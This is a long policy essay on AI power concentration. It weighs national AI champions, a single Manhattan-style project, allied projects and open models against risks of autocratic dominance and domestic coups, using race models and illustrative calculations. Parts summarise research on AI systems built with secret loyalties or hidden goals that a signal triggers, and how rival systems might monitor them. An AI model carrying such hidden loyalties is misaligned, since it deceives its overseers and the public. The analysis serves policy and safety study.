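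A president has the authority to demand open loyalty, while a chief executive would have a better chance of hiding it. Either could gain exclusive access, which doesn't require the state to have adopted AI. These routes also reinforce one another, since someone with much better AI than the auditors have could conceal loyalties that the auditors would otherwise find.

Forethought said in its April 2025 report that all of this depends on AI far more capable than the systems of the time. The stages have advanced unevenly since then. Developers already hold back their most dangerous systems. Anthropic, for example, put safeguards between ordinary users and the full abilities of Mythos. Axios reported in January 2026 that AI did 90 per cent of the programming for Anthropic's products, though programming is only part of research and people still decided what to build. The first stage has hardly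 begun, because the leading developers keep overtaking one another. Armed forces use AI for planning and analysis but have not replaced soldiers with it.

Building secret loyalties into AI seems the least likely route to power for now. Researchers have trained models with a hidden goal that a particular signal triggers, but Forethought judged in 2025 that it would be very difficult to give a widely used system a secret loyalty without colleagues noticing. It fears that this protection will weaken as AI replaces those colleagues. But a would-be ruler could seize power without automating a whole army. Some of the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 needed only a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed out.

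An elected leader could use AI to do great damage with powers the government already has. Governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, an administration could check every tax return and permit belonging to its opponents and prosecute each small mistake. Amodei similarly says that the American government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the constitution. Until recently nobody could have listened to them all, but AI could transcribe them and work out who was loyal.

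Public ownership of AI companies could add to this danger. Forethought compares AI to oil, which has often let governments rely less on taxes and respond less to what their citizens want. The 5 per cent stake in OpenAI that officials have discussed would be far too small to have this effect, but the half of every large AI company that Senator Sanders proposes might be large enough.

### Why a weapon against rivals may also work at home

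Forethought's scenarios require many things to go wrong. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion from what supporters of an AI race already believe. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence is coming and would win wars, and ask what would follow inside the country that got it first.

If an AI system could overcome the Chinese armed forces, including their nuclear weapons, the company, project leader or security officials controlling it would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the United States. Congress and the courts have no forces that could resist such a system, so democracy would depend on the goodwill of the few people in charge. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the system would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. They doubt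 that anyone could work out how to build such a system during a race, which requires speed and secrecy and leaves no time for public debate.

Power abroad is less certain to bring power at home than they suggest. For decades American presidents have controlled enough nuclear weapons to destroy any country, and none has been able to use them to overrule Congress. Nuclear weapons are no use for arresting a senator or finding out who is organising a protest. If AI gave the United States its advantage by locating submarines or shooting down missiles, a president couldn't use it to overrule Congress either. Superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense is different because it is general. A system that could plan a military campaign, break into computers and run millions of drones could also police a city.

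The argument therefore applies fully only to people who expect roughly that kind of AI to decide the contest. ITIF's case for large technology companies does not depend on superintelligence, so *The Manhattan Trap* barely applies to it. Aschenbrenner's case does depend on it, and he recognizes this, so he would not leave the system with a private company. But giving the system to the government would transfer the power without reducing it.

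### The garrison state, and how America avoided it

Americans had a version of this argument long before AI. In *The Garrison State* (1941), the political scientist Harold Lasswell suggested that the world might be moving towards states in which "specialists on violence" were the most powerful group. He expected the soldier to replace the businessman as the dominant figure (opening paragraph, quoted in full in Fust, *Good for the Military*, 2019). He also described mixed forms, in which those who monopolised the ruling party shared power with those who monopolised the market.

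The new rulers would limit the production of consumer goods, spread propaganda and force unskilled workers and opponents to work. Lasswell thought this outcome probable but not inevitable, according to Petersen's (2003) summary in *Lecture 2*. His mixed form is the prediction that most resembles a national champion in AI, because the champion's owners and the governing party would depend on each other to keep their positions.

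President Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, gave the best-known warning of this kind in his farewell address on 17 January 1961. A huge permanent army and a large arms industry were new to the United States. Eaton (1961), in *Eisenhower cautions against 'Military-Industrial Complex' in farewell address*, reported that night that Eisenhower had asked the government to guard against their "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought". The word "unsought" means that the danger can arise without anyone plotting it. Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei in February 2026 as similarly uneasy that power was concentrating in AI companies "almost overnight, almost by accident".

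In his *Farewell Address*, Eisenhower (1961) also worried about research. It had become so complex and costly that laboratory task forces were overshadowing the lone inventor, and the federal government commissioned or directed more of it every year. He feared that government money would come to dominate scholars and that public policy would become the "captive of a scientific-technological elite". These fears correspond, respectively, to the state commanding companies and companies capturing the state. His main safeguard was an alert and knowledgeable public, which is hard to have when the most important research is secret.

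The political scientist Aaron Friedberg gave the most hopeful answer to Lasswell. *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (Friedberg, 2000) examines how the United States built its military power between 1945 and about 1961 by raising money and soldiers and directing arms production, military research and the industries that supported them. In each case, influential people proposed a stronger and more intrusive state than the country ended up with. They failed partly because Congress and the president could block each other and partly because many Americans, including some presidents, sincerely distrusted government power.

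Friedberg argues that this restraint helped the United States outlast the Soviet Union. It prevented the worst excesses of state control, so the economy stayed productive, technology kept improving and voters kept supporting a contest that lasted more than 40 years. Limits on the state therefore seem to have been among the reasons the United States won the Cold War, which counts against premise 5, that a country may have to give up freedom at home to win.

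Some historians reply that the United States did build a national security state. Friedberg accepts that the government grew a great deal, but thinks it grew much less than one might have expected given the Soviet threat. Others say the government could stay weak because nuclear weapons let it defend the country cheaply. Friedberg answers that nuclear weapons allowed for several strategies, some of which would have needed a far stronger state, and that the Soviet Union had the same weapons but made very different choices.

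Friedberg says that domestic limits appear to have contributed to the result. A reviewer, Domin (2002), goes further and writes that the strategy worked precisely because the government did not infringe on its citizens' freedoms. That is too generous, because the government conscripted young men until 1973, dismissed employees for suspected disloyalty and had the FBI spy on civil rights leaders. Friedberg also thinks the consequences could have been catastrophic if the most determined opponents of strong government had got their way after 1945, because the United States would have abandoned its allies.

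His history is good evidence that a democracy can compete for decades without militarising its whole society, but it is one case, and the Soviet Union had many weaknesses unrelated to American restraint. It is also less reassuring about AI than it first seems. The American state had to bargain during the Cold War because it needed large numbers of taxpayers, conscripts, scientists and factory workers, and if Forethought is right, AI would reduce that need.

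### Where companies rank among the dangers

Amodei accepts more of premise 5 than Katzke and Futerman do. He lists those who might use AI to seize or abuse power, in order of severity. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because it combines strong AI, autocratic government and existing mass surveillance. Democracies with advanced AI come next, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies.

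He admits that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to include AI companies in his ranking. They control the data centres, understand the models best and talk to tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to manipulate. He ranks them below states because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or at least look very suspicious.

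That reason holds for an ordinary company, but it weakens as the company becomes a national champion. Official backing gives the firm some of the state's legitimacy. Contracts connect it to military networks, and secrecy makes activity that would once have looked suspicious seem routine. Amodei's second and fourth dangers would then merge, with the company supplying the expertise and the government the authority.

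He still wants democracies to use AI for defence, though "carefully and within limits". He compares democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He thinks mass surveillance of citizens and mass propaganda should be off limits, and would support new laws or even a constitutional amendment to ban them. He finds autonomous weapons a harder case because a democracy may need them. His main fear is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", and he thinks other branches of government might have to oversee such weapons directly. He also thinks ordinary corporate governance cannot handle the power AI companies will have. He suggests that these companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware privately or let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability.

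Anthropic sells AI to the American armed forces and wants limits on how they use it, so this position suits the company, but few chief executives tell the public to treat their industry as a threat. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about export controls, but in *On The Adolescence of Technology* he objects to Amodei's adversarial description of the contest and commitment to racing. The objection to racing bears on premise 5. If every developer believes that others will go ahead regardless, each has a reason to accept more concentration at home than it would otherwise think safe.

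### What keeps the danger small

People who defend premise 5 can point to institutions that work today. A judge struck down the broadest part of the government's ban on Anthropic, against the president's wishes. Voters can replace the president and Congress on fixed dates that neither can easily change. Reporters learned of the list of AI champions before the government announced it. Developers also compete for staff and customers, so each has a reason to expose a rival's misconduct.

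Competition between developers can also protect against hidden loyalties. Forethought points out that if several developers are about equally good, their systems can monitor one another in sensitive settings, and an auditor can use one company's AI to examine another's. It therefore advises armed forces to buy from several suppliers. Consolidation would give up this protection unless it stopped well short of a single developer.

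They can also argue that autocratic dominance would be much worse than anything likely to happen at home. No independent courts or competitive elections restrain the Chinese government, and foreigners under its power would have even less say than its own citizens. A democracy that goes wrong often keeps enough of its institutions to recover. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon four months after he declared martial law, and the country elected a new president two months later.

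This argument is sound for the kinds of abuse that democracies have suffered so far. It is weaker for the kind Forethought describes, in which the new ruler no longer needs soldiers or officials and so has little to fear from them. Such a ruler might stay in power indefinitely. If the ruler's country also had a decisive strategic advantage, the rest of the world would be as defenceless against it as against a victorious China. The two outcomes would then differ mostly in how likely they are.

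### Three imagined arrangements

How well these protections work depends on how a country organises its AI. Suppose first that the government merges the leading developers into one laboratory that works in secret and answers only to the president. The president could easily arrange both open loyalty and exclusive access, since the president would give the orders and nobody else would have comparable AI. Courts could still rule against an abuse, but only if somebody knew about it and brought a case. Katzke and Futerman's argument applies to this case almost unchanged.

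If four rival laboratories sold to one government customer, a chief executive who wanted to seize power would have three capable competitors watching, and hidden loyalties would be harder to keep secret. This arrangement offers much less protection against the government itself, because if one company refuses to help with surveillance, officials can turn to the other three, as the Pentagon could when Anthropic refused.

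In the last arrangement, courts and legislators oversee the same four laboratories and can see what they do. Members of every major party would learn what the most capable systems can do and what the government uses them for, as Forethought recommends. A president could no longer switch suppliers quietly, and the opposition would know what to ask. This comes closest to the conditions Friedberg describes, in which Congress could say no because it knew what the executive wanted.

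| Claim in defence of premise 5 | One laboratory under a president | Four laboratories, one customer | Four laboratories open to courts and legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts can stop abuses | Rarely, because few people would know | Yes, if a company is willing to sue | Yes, with evidence of their own |
| Voters can remove those responsible | Doubtful, if the president can use the laboratory in a campaign | Yes, but they may not know what the government does with AI | Yes, and the opposition can inform them |
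| The press can expose abuses | Only through a leak | Often, since rivals and their staff have reasons to talk | Often, with public hearings to report on |
| Rival firms watch one another | No | Yes, if the customer lets them test each other's systems | Yes |
| It makes autocratic dominance less likely | Perhaps, through pooled computing power and tighter secrecy | About as much as today | About as much as today, with some risk of leaks |

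The last arrangement has drawbacks. Each extra person who knows a secret is another person a foreign spy can bribe. Legislators also need experts to interpret what they see, and most of those experts work for the companies. If legislators had to rely on one laboratory's AI to explain its own behaviour, the inspection would be worth little. And if one party controlled the presidency, Congress and most of the courts, its legislators might not act on what they saw.

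A single laboratory also has advantages. Forethought accepts that it could ease the pressure to race, spend more on safety and protect its models better against theft, and advises governments to choose it only if they need it to reduce such risks. Even then, it wants legislative committees and courts to oversee the laboratory, and no one official to have too much control. A laboratory answerable only to a president would lack these checks. How many people can inspect the laboratories is a separate choice from how many laboratories there are, and probably matters more for restraining a government.

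### Weighing one risk against the other

Premise 5 compares two dangers, so it should be possible to write the comparison down. Let a₀ be the chance that an autocratic government comes to dominate the world through AI if a democracy does not consolidate its developers, and a₁ the chance if it does. Let h₀ and h₁ be the corresponding chances that somebody seizes power at home. A is the harm of autocratic dominance and H the harm of a seizure of power. Without consolidation the expected harm is a₀A + h₀H, and with it the expected harm is a₁A + h₁H. Consolidation is worth it only if the second sum is smaller, which means that

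(a₀ − a₁) × A > (h₁ − h₀) × H.

Concentrating AI power in a few national champions is justified only if it lowers the expected harm from autocratic dominance (its chance multiplied by the harm it would do) by more than it raises the expected harm from a seizure of power at home.

Suppose consolidation cuts the chance of autocratic dominance from 20 to 15 per cent but raises the chance of concentrated AI power undermining democracy at home from 2 to 8 per cent. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. If the two outcomes are equally bad, consolidation does more harm than good, because the 6-point rise outweighs the 5-point fall. If autocratic dominance is 1.5 times as bad, consolidation does more good than harm, because the 5-point fall then counts as 7.5. The harm and benefit are equal if autocratic dominance is 1.2 times as bad.

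A defence of premise 5 has to show how much consolidation would change the probability of each danger. The usual defence argues only that China's victory would be worse than a powerful OpenAI, or that it is more likely. In the example, autocratic dominance is the more likely danger both before and after consolidation (15 per cent against 8 per cent after), yet consolidation is still not justified if the two harms are equal. Andreessen's claim that a Chinese victory is the greatest risk of AI does not establish the size of either change.

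Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer:

| Invented case | Chance of autocratic dominance | Chance of a seizure at home | How many times worse autocratic dominance must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 20% to 15% | 2% to 8% | 1.2 |
| Good oversight at home | 20% to 15% | 2% to 5% | 0.6 |
| The rival speeds up in response | 20% to 18% | 2% to 8% | 3 |
| Chip controls have already cut the risk abroad | 17% to 15% | 2% to 8% | 3 |
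| The rival speeds up and gains more than it loses | 20% to 21% | 2% to 8% | No figure is high enough |

The second row is the best case for backing a few firms. If courts and legislators could keep the rise at home to 3 points, consolidation would pass even if a seizure of power at home were somewhat worse than autocratic dominance. A government that wanted to rely on premise 5 would therefore have to build that oversight before consolidating. In practice it would probably consolidate first, because the urgency that justifies consolidation also makes oversight look like delay.

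The case in which the rival speeds up deserves the most attention, because the inequality holds the rival's behaviour fixed. Katzke and Futerman think China would ignore an American project only if it did not understand what superintelligence meant, did not know about the project, or expected to win anyway. The project would be hard to hide because of the electricity and chips it would need. Katzke and Futerman also expect rivals to try to steal the results and, if theft failed, to consider attacking the data centres. Consolidation therefore gains little unless the project can prevent theft, and preventing theft makes war more likely.

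They describe the choice facing both countries as a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better when 10p > 1 + p, which is true if the chance that the rival holds back is more than one in nine.

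That threshold depends heavily on the 10. If restraint by both sides were worth only 3, because each would still fear that the other was cheating, p would have to exceed one half. The example shows that an American policy that makes Chinese restraint less likely does harm that the inequality leaves out, though it doesn't show that China would cooperate. Observers in Beijing would very probably see a merger of the leading American laboratories as the start of a race.

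The inequality also leaves out the risk that people lose control of the AI. In the starting example, where autocratic dominance is 1.5 times as bad as a seizure at home, consolidation comes out ahead, 7.5 to 6. That advantage would disappear if consolidation also raised the chance of losing control by one percentage point and losing control were as bad as autocratic dominance. Katzke and Futerman expect a race to raise this risk, whereas Forethought thinks a single project might lower it. Neither gives numbers, so even the direction of the change is uncertain.

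If consolidation gives the United States a decisive lead, anyone who then seizes power in Washington also gets that lead, so the harms (H) grow with the policy's success.

A government that keeps several developers can still merge them later if China pulls ahead, and would lose only some months by waiting. Separating them after a merger would be much harder, particularly if the merged laboratory had become essential to the armed forces. When the estimates are as poor as these, that is a reason to delay a merger.

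## One project, a few firms or many developers

A democracy could put its most advanced AI work into one project, leave it to three to five competing laboratories, as the United States roughly does now, or help many more organisations build and study AI. These structures differ in how fast the technology advances, how well models are protected from theft, how tempted developers are to cut corners on safety, and how well outsiders can check the people in charge. Because merging laboratories into one project could be hard to undo, the project would have to offer much more than the arrangement it replaces.

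### A Manhattan Project for AI

The best-known official call for a national project is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commission, which advises Congress on how trade with China affects national security, asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. All 12 commissioners approved the report, including Aaron Friedberg, whose history of the Cold War attributes America's success partly to limits on the state.

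Despite its name, the commission's proposed Manhattan Project comes closer to backing a few national champions than to building a single laboratory. The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with "leading" AI, cloud and data-centre companies "and others". It did not ask the companies to merge, or the government to own what they built. It also wanted AI supplies to have a DX rating, the highest priority in the system that decides which orders a supplier must fill first. A start-up without a rated contract might have to wait while its chips went to a larger rival.

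The commission reasoned in its chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) that a lead in key technologies, especially those with first-mover advantages, will tip the balance of power. But it also found that the United States already led in AI models and computing power, and it listed the inefficiency of state-directed innovation among China's disadvantages. A state-directed American programme would risk the same inefficiency.

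### What one project would gain and lose

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, the institute that studied AI-enabled coups, says the overall effect of merging Western AGI projects into one is very unclear. Its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power.

Pooling the leading laboratories' chips might bring a one-time gain of seven to 12 months, but Forethought expects a government project to be more bureaucratic and to try fewer ideas. China might respond by merging its own laboratories, perhaps faster than America did, or by blockading Taiwan to slow the Americans down. A longer lead could still make the world safer, since a country that is far ahead has time to stop and test. But a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to tell voters it was pausing.

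The strongest argument for a single project is that it would be easier to protect from theft, because a thief facing several laboratories needs to breach only one. Suppose four laboratories each have a 20 per cent chance of having their best model stolen in a given year. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. A single project with the same defences would face a 20 per cent risk. Even if its greater value attracted enough attacks to double that risk, it would still be safer than the four laboratories together. But if the government helped all four cut their risk to 5 per cent, their combined risk would fall to 19 per cent.

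These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the argument depends on whether the government can protect several laboratories well. Forethought sees no reason in principle why it couldn't, though it says it has no special expertise in security. It adds that a very large project would have more staff and buildings to guard.

On safety, a merger would end the race between American companies but might intensify the one with China. It would also end some useful competition. Companies look for faults in rivals' systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and make safer products when customers can tell the difference. Forethought calls these "races to the top" and thinks regulation could restrain harmful racing without a merger.

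The paper's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. The project would have no competitor with the skill and motive to expose misconduct, and no need to sell its best systems to anyone. It would also grow close to the White House, because a president can pay much more attention to one project than to five.

A single project could still leave room for many companies if it only trained and tested the basic models, then let those companies adapt and sell them. But the government could end that arrangement at any time, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good models to survive.

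Forethought's conclusion also depends on its estimate that there is a less than 10 per cent chance that AI with the wrong goals causes a catastrophe. Someone who thinks the danger is much greater, and that one careful project would reduce it, could accept all of Forethought's reasoning about power and still prefer a merger.

### Sharing the project with allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a partnership led by the United States that would include the governments of allied democracies in Europe and Asia and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Google and OpenAI. His model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds with money and parts from several allies. He acknowledges that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

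The partners would order the next generation of AI chips in advance and use them to train one trial model at a site in the United States, under the protection of American security agencies. If that worked, they would build a larger cluster every year or two. Eventually the project would get the newest chips first, and perhaps exclusively. Companies could buy them once the project had moved on to the next generation. Private companies would still be allowed to train frontier models, but they would lack the chips to do it. Belfield accepts that this would reduce Western frontier development "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

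He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, but second on security and last on feasibility. One of his better arguments for it is that a president could not easily plan a surprise attack with a system that several governments helped to run. The rankings are his own judgement, and he doesn't claim they settle the debate.

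Belfield's case has since weakened. He thought the clusters of 2030 might cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so building one would mean "betting the company". But four American companies planned to invest that much between them in 2026 alone, so governments do not need to pool their money to keep AI advancing.

The other problem is that allies might have little say. Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions after notifying or consulting its partners, who could leave if they were unhappy. After the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, allied governments will want a binding right of access before they pay for a cluster on American soil. They have some bargaining power because the project would need their chips and machinery, but Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also depend on the United States for their defence.

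In *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought has since drafted a treaty for a jointly run project, but calls it a work in progress.

### Why rivals might not let one project finish

Eric Schmidt, who opposed breaking up large technology companies because of China, also opposes a Manhattan Project for AI. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI. They argue that such a project assumes China would do nothing while the United States gained permanent control over it.

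Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, like Katzke and Futerman, expect China to respond to a US project with theft and perhaps attacks on the data centres. Between those two steps, they add cyberattacks that spoil training runs. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and think it could deter both countries from trying to take control of the world with AI. Fortune (2025) describes their alternative to such a project as a mixture of deterrence, transparency and international cooperation.

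Hendrycks gave a more practical reason in an interview with Lawfare, which is that neither country can assume it will have a substantial lead. A seven-month lead would be a weak basis for a plan that might provoke an attack.

MAIM works only if each country can see how far the other has got, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. A government might overlook a breakthrough, or mistake ordinary work for a rush to build superintelligence and attack. Rivals also have to believe that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the strategy, accepts that this is a high bar.

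These objections weaken the proposed alternative more than they weaken the criticism of a single project. If rivals can't see clearly, a secret national programme seems even more likely to frighten them. China could also sabotage a private laboratory, for example by attacking one of OpenAI's data centres. But an attack on one of four laboratories would leave the other three working, so China would have less reason to attack.

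### Why more competitors can mean less caution

The best formal argument for having fewer developers comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI:

1. There are n teams. Each has an ability c, a random number between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins.
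3. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everybody.
4. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e is the enmity between teams. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's ability, including their own, and that all teams take the same precautions. Each then wins with probability 1/n. If one team raises s by a tiny amount d, it gains about d/n, because its AI will be safer if it wins. But its chance of winning falls by about d/μ, and each victory it loses costs it es, the difference between a safe win of its own and a rival's. Nobody has a reason to change course when the gain equals the loss, so 1/n = es/μ and

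s = μ / (n × e),

with a maximum of 1.

If μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams would both take complete precautions. Four teams would each take half the precautions, and the chance of disaster would be 50 per cent. Each of the four would prefer that everyone were more careful, but none would want to slow down alone.

The formula also shows that how careful teams are depends on the enmity between them as well as their number. Four teams would be as careful as two if their enmity were half as great. OpenAI's 2018 charter includes a promise that could reduce enmity. If a safety-conscious project gets close to artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it instead. In this model, a binding version of that promise could do as much good as a merger.

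Knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous, a result that Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. If everybody's ability is public, the strongest team needs only enough speed to stop the runner-up from overtaking it. With a lead of Δ in ability, it can take precautions of Δ/e. A leader who is far ahead can therefore be very careful, but leads are usually small when there are many teams. In the four-team example, making abilities public lowers average precautions from 0.5 to about 0.39. This finding weighs against having laboratories publish their progress, although in practice openness also lets regulators and customers see who is being careless.

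This result depends heavily on several assumptions. It assumes a single race with one winner, and no accidents along the way that might teach the other teams caution. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, though in practice a more reliable AI model may also sell better. The danger is smaller when skill matters more than risk-taking, which corresponds to a higher μ. Finally, the result assumes there is no regulator. If a law set the same minimum precautions for all four teams, and inspectors could enforce it, no team would fall behind the others by complying.

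Merging the American laboratories would still leave more than one team in the race, which is the most important point for national policy. Suppose that four American developers and one Chinese developer are racing, with enmity of 0.4. With μ still at 1, the formula gives s = 1 / (5 × 0.4) = 0.5. If each country then forms a national project and enmity rises to 1, there are only two teams, but s is still 1 / (2 × 1) = 0.5, so the merger would not improve safety. *AI race*, an encyclopaedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that a race between governments could make a war between great powers more likely than a race between companies would.

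There is little direct evidence on how real laboratories behave when a rival gets close. In the simulated races that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran, players running companies usually stressed safety to governments but often neglected it in private. They seldom cooperated unless a government stepped in with a partnership or nationalisation. This fits the model, but unlike real companies, the players didn't have to deal with customers, courts or their own engineers.

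### What rivalry among a few laboratories depends on

People who want three to five competing laboratories expect most of the benefits of scale without the dangers of a monopoly. They expect the laboratories to try different ideas, keep prices down, expose one another's false claims about safety and give the government a replacement if one model proves flawed. The leading laboratories have repeatedly overtaken one another, which suggests that they do try different ideas.

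The answer also depends on how independent the laboratories are. If one customer provided most of their income, none of them could afford to refuse its terms as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's. For now, most of their revenue comes from ordinary businesses and consumers, which protects their independence better than any contract clause.

A shared chip supplier could decide which laboratories stay in the race. Belfield's plan relies on this, since it would absorb private projects by controlling who gets the newest chips. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep several customers, because a single customer could bargain much harder over prices. But a government that controlled Nvidia's order book, through a DX rating for instance, might have other priorities. Google is less exposed because it designs its own chips, though it still needs outside factories to make them. A blockade of Taiwan would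 hold up all the laboratories, however many there were.

Competition can also weaken when rival developers have common owners. Suppose a price cut would raise OpenAI's profit by $100 million and lower Anthropic's by $80 million. An investor with 10 per cent of OpenAI alone would gain $10 million. An investor with 10 per cent of both companies would gain only $2 million, and would have much less reason to press for the cut. Microsoft and Nvidia have agreed to invest in both. If the government took equal stakes in every leading developer, as Altman has suggested, it would be a common owner too.

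One advantage of common owners is that they care less which laboratory wins. In the race model this lowers e, so the laboratories can be more careful. But it also weakens the rivalry that supporters of competition rely on for speed and scrutiny. A common owner that told its laboratories to slow down for safety could just as easily tell them not to criticise each other.

### Public computing power

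A country can help many developers and still keep its leading laboratories. The simplest way is for the government to buy or rent computing power and share it among universities, start-ups and public bodies. In *AI, Innovation and the Public Good*, Kilic (2025) argues that newcomers cannot compete on fair terms while a few companies hold the chips, data and cloud services. She wants public investment in research that depends less on those companies.

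The National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR, in January 2024, through which researchers apply for time on government and private machines. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a computer with 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips that opened in Bristol in July 2025. The European Union's joint programme, EuroHPC, has a larger machine in Germany called JUPITER. The biggest American plan, which the Energy Department announced in October 2025, is a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory.

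The budgets look tiny beside private spending. The four companies that planned to invest $725 billion in 2026 spend about $2 billion a day:

| Programme | Announced budget | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, as a federal task force proposed it in 2023 | $2.6 billion over six years | 31 hours |
| NAIRR operations centre, as the National Science Foundation advertised it in 2025 | Up to $35 million over five years | 25 minutes |
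| Expansion of Britain's AI Research Resource by 2030 | About £1 billion | 16 hours |
| European Union fund for AI "gigafactories", with private partners | €20 billion | 12 days |

The comparison is a little unfair because much of the private money pays for serving customers. It also understates how useful public machines are. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours. Isambard-AI's chips are from the same generation and could do the same work in about three weeks if they were used for nothing else. A medium-sized country can therefore afford to reproduce a model that was nearly the best in the world at the end of 2024.

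The strongest objection is that this would help researchers follow the frontier but not reach it. Linking several public machines would not solve the problem, because exchanging data over long distances would slow training. Belfield cites an experiment in which training a small model across separate sites took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. The American pilot also depends on the companies it might free researchers from. Microsoft promised it $20 million in cloud credits, and Nvidia promised $30 million in computing and software.

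But a public computer can be worth having even if it never produces the world's best model, because engineers can learn on it and academics can use it to test companies' safety claims. Public computers slow AI development very little, since they use so few of the world's chips. The main security drawback is having to vet more users.

### Open-weight models

A newcomer that starts from an open-weight model can avoid most of the cost of training. It can adapt the model to a language or an industry and run it on any suitable machine. Researchers can also examine how the model works without asking its developer.

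Foreign rivals can also download a published model, without having to steal it. This objection is especially strong for anyone whose main aim is to stay ahead of China. If OpenAI published its best model on the day it was ready, Chinese developers would immediately gain about seven months. They could study it, build on it and use it for military work, and OpenAI could not recall it if somebody found a way to make it dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that terrorists and criminals could use capable models to write malicious software or design a virus.

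Waiting a year to publish American models would partly answer this objection, because the best Chinese developers would normally have something better by then and would learn little from the older models. Forethought suggests a narrower version that would require the leader to sell models to its rivals that were trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If Korinek is right that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, these models would also be about a year old.

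A delay does less to stop a criminal group, which has no model of its own, and mainly gives hospitals, banks and software companies a year to prepare. But Chinese developers already publish models only months behind the best closed ones, so withholding old American models would keep few capabilities from criminals. The case for withholding a model that could help design a biological weapon is much stronger, and a government could decide whether to withhold each model separately.

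Publishing weights also slows development, because the developer loses sales that would help pay for its next model. A developer might therefore expect compensation. Open weights don't by themselves increase the number of organisations able to train a frontier model, so everyone who relies on them depends on somebody continuing to pay for new ones.

### Separating clouds from models

Law professors Ganesh Sitaraman, who made the security case for breaking up Big Tech, and Tejas Narechania want to regulate AI with the tools used for railways and utilities. They treat chips, cloud services, models and applications as separate layers of the industry. A company that controls one layer can use it to favour its own business in the next, much as a railway that owned coal mines could charge rival mines more to carry their coal. Congress responded in 1906 by barring railways from carrying most goods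 they had produced themselves.

A similar rule for AI would stop a company from both running a large cloud service and selling its own models. Google would have to separate Gemini from its cloud business. A milder rule would let Google keep both but require it to offer outside developers the same chips, prices and waiting times as its own researchers. Both rules address the situation in which Anthropic rents computing power from a direct competitor.

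Separating cloud companies from model developers could slow AI development considerably. Google designs its chips, data centres and models together, which would be harder for two independent companies. Cloud companies have also funded much of the competition they are supposed to threaten, through their investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. In its search case against Google, the Justice Department originally wanted the company to sell its stake in Anthropic, but dropped that demand in March 2025 after Anthropic objected. Anthropic could probably manage without such investors now, but a newly founded laboratory might still need them.

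Equal-treatment rules would cause less delay but need constant policing. A cloud company could offer everybody the same price and still give its own team the better engineers or the first working batch of chips. Regulators would need to see its internal records and employ people who know what to look for.

Ordinary antitrust lawsuits require no new law, and the American cases against dominant companies have often helped outside inventors, but such lawsuits are slow. The Justice Department sued Google four months after OpenAI released GPT-3. The judge ruled on remedies in September 2025, a month after the release of GPT-5, and declined to break the company up. The AI market might change just as much before a lawsuit filed today reaches judgment. Blocking a merger is quicker, so it is probably the best way for antitrust to keep several laboratories in the race.

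### Support with conditions

Governments can also attach conditions to the help they already give. In *Fighting for Democracy Amid the AI Race*, von Thun and Stienon warn that public investment in AI may strengthen corporate control of the technology and undermine the democratic values that winning the race is supposed to defend. They work at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and want industrial policy to strengthen democratic control over the economy as well as produce more AI.

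In return for federal land and a quick connection to the power grid, for example, a data centre operator might have to sell a tenth of its capacity to universities and start-ups at cost. A developer might have to admit independent auditors or give up exclusive deals with cloud companies. The CHIPS Act set a precedent for such conditions by barring companies that took its subsidies from expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years.

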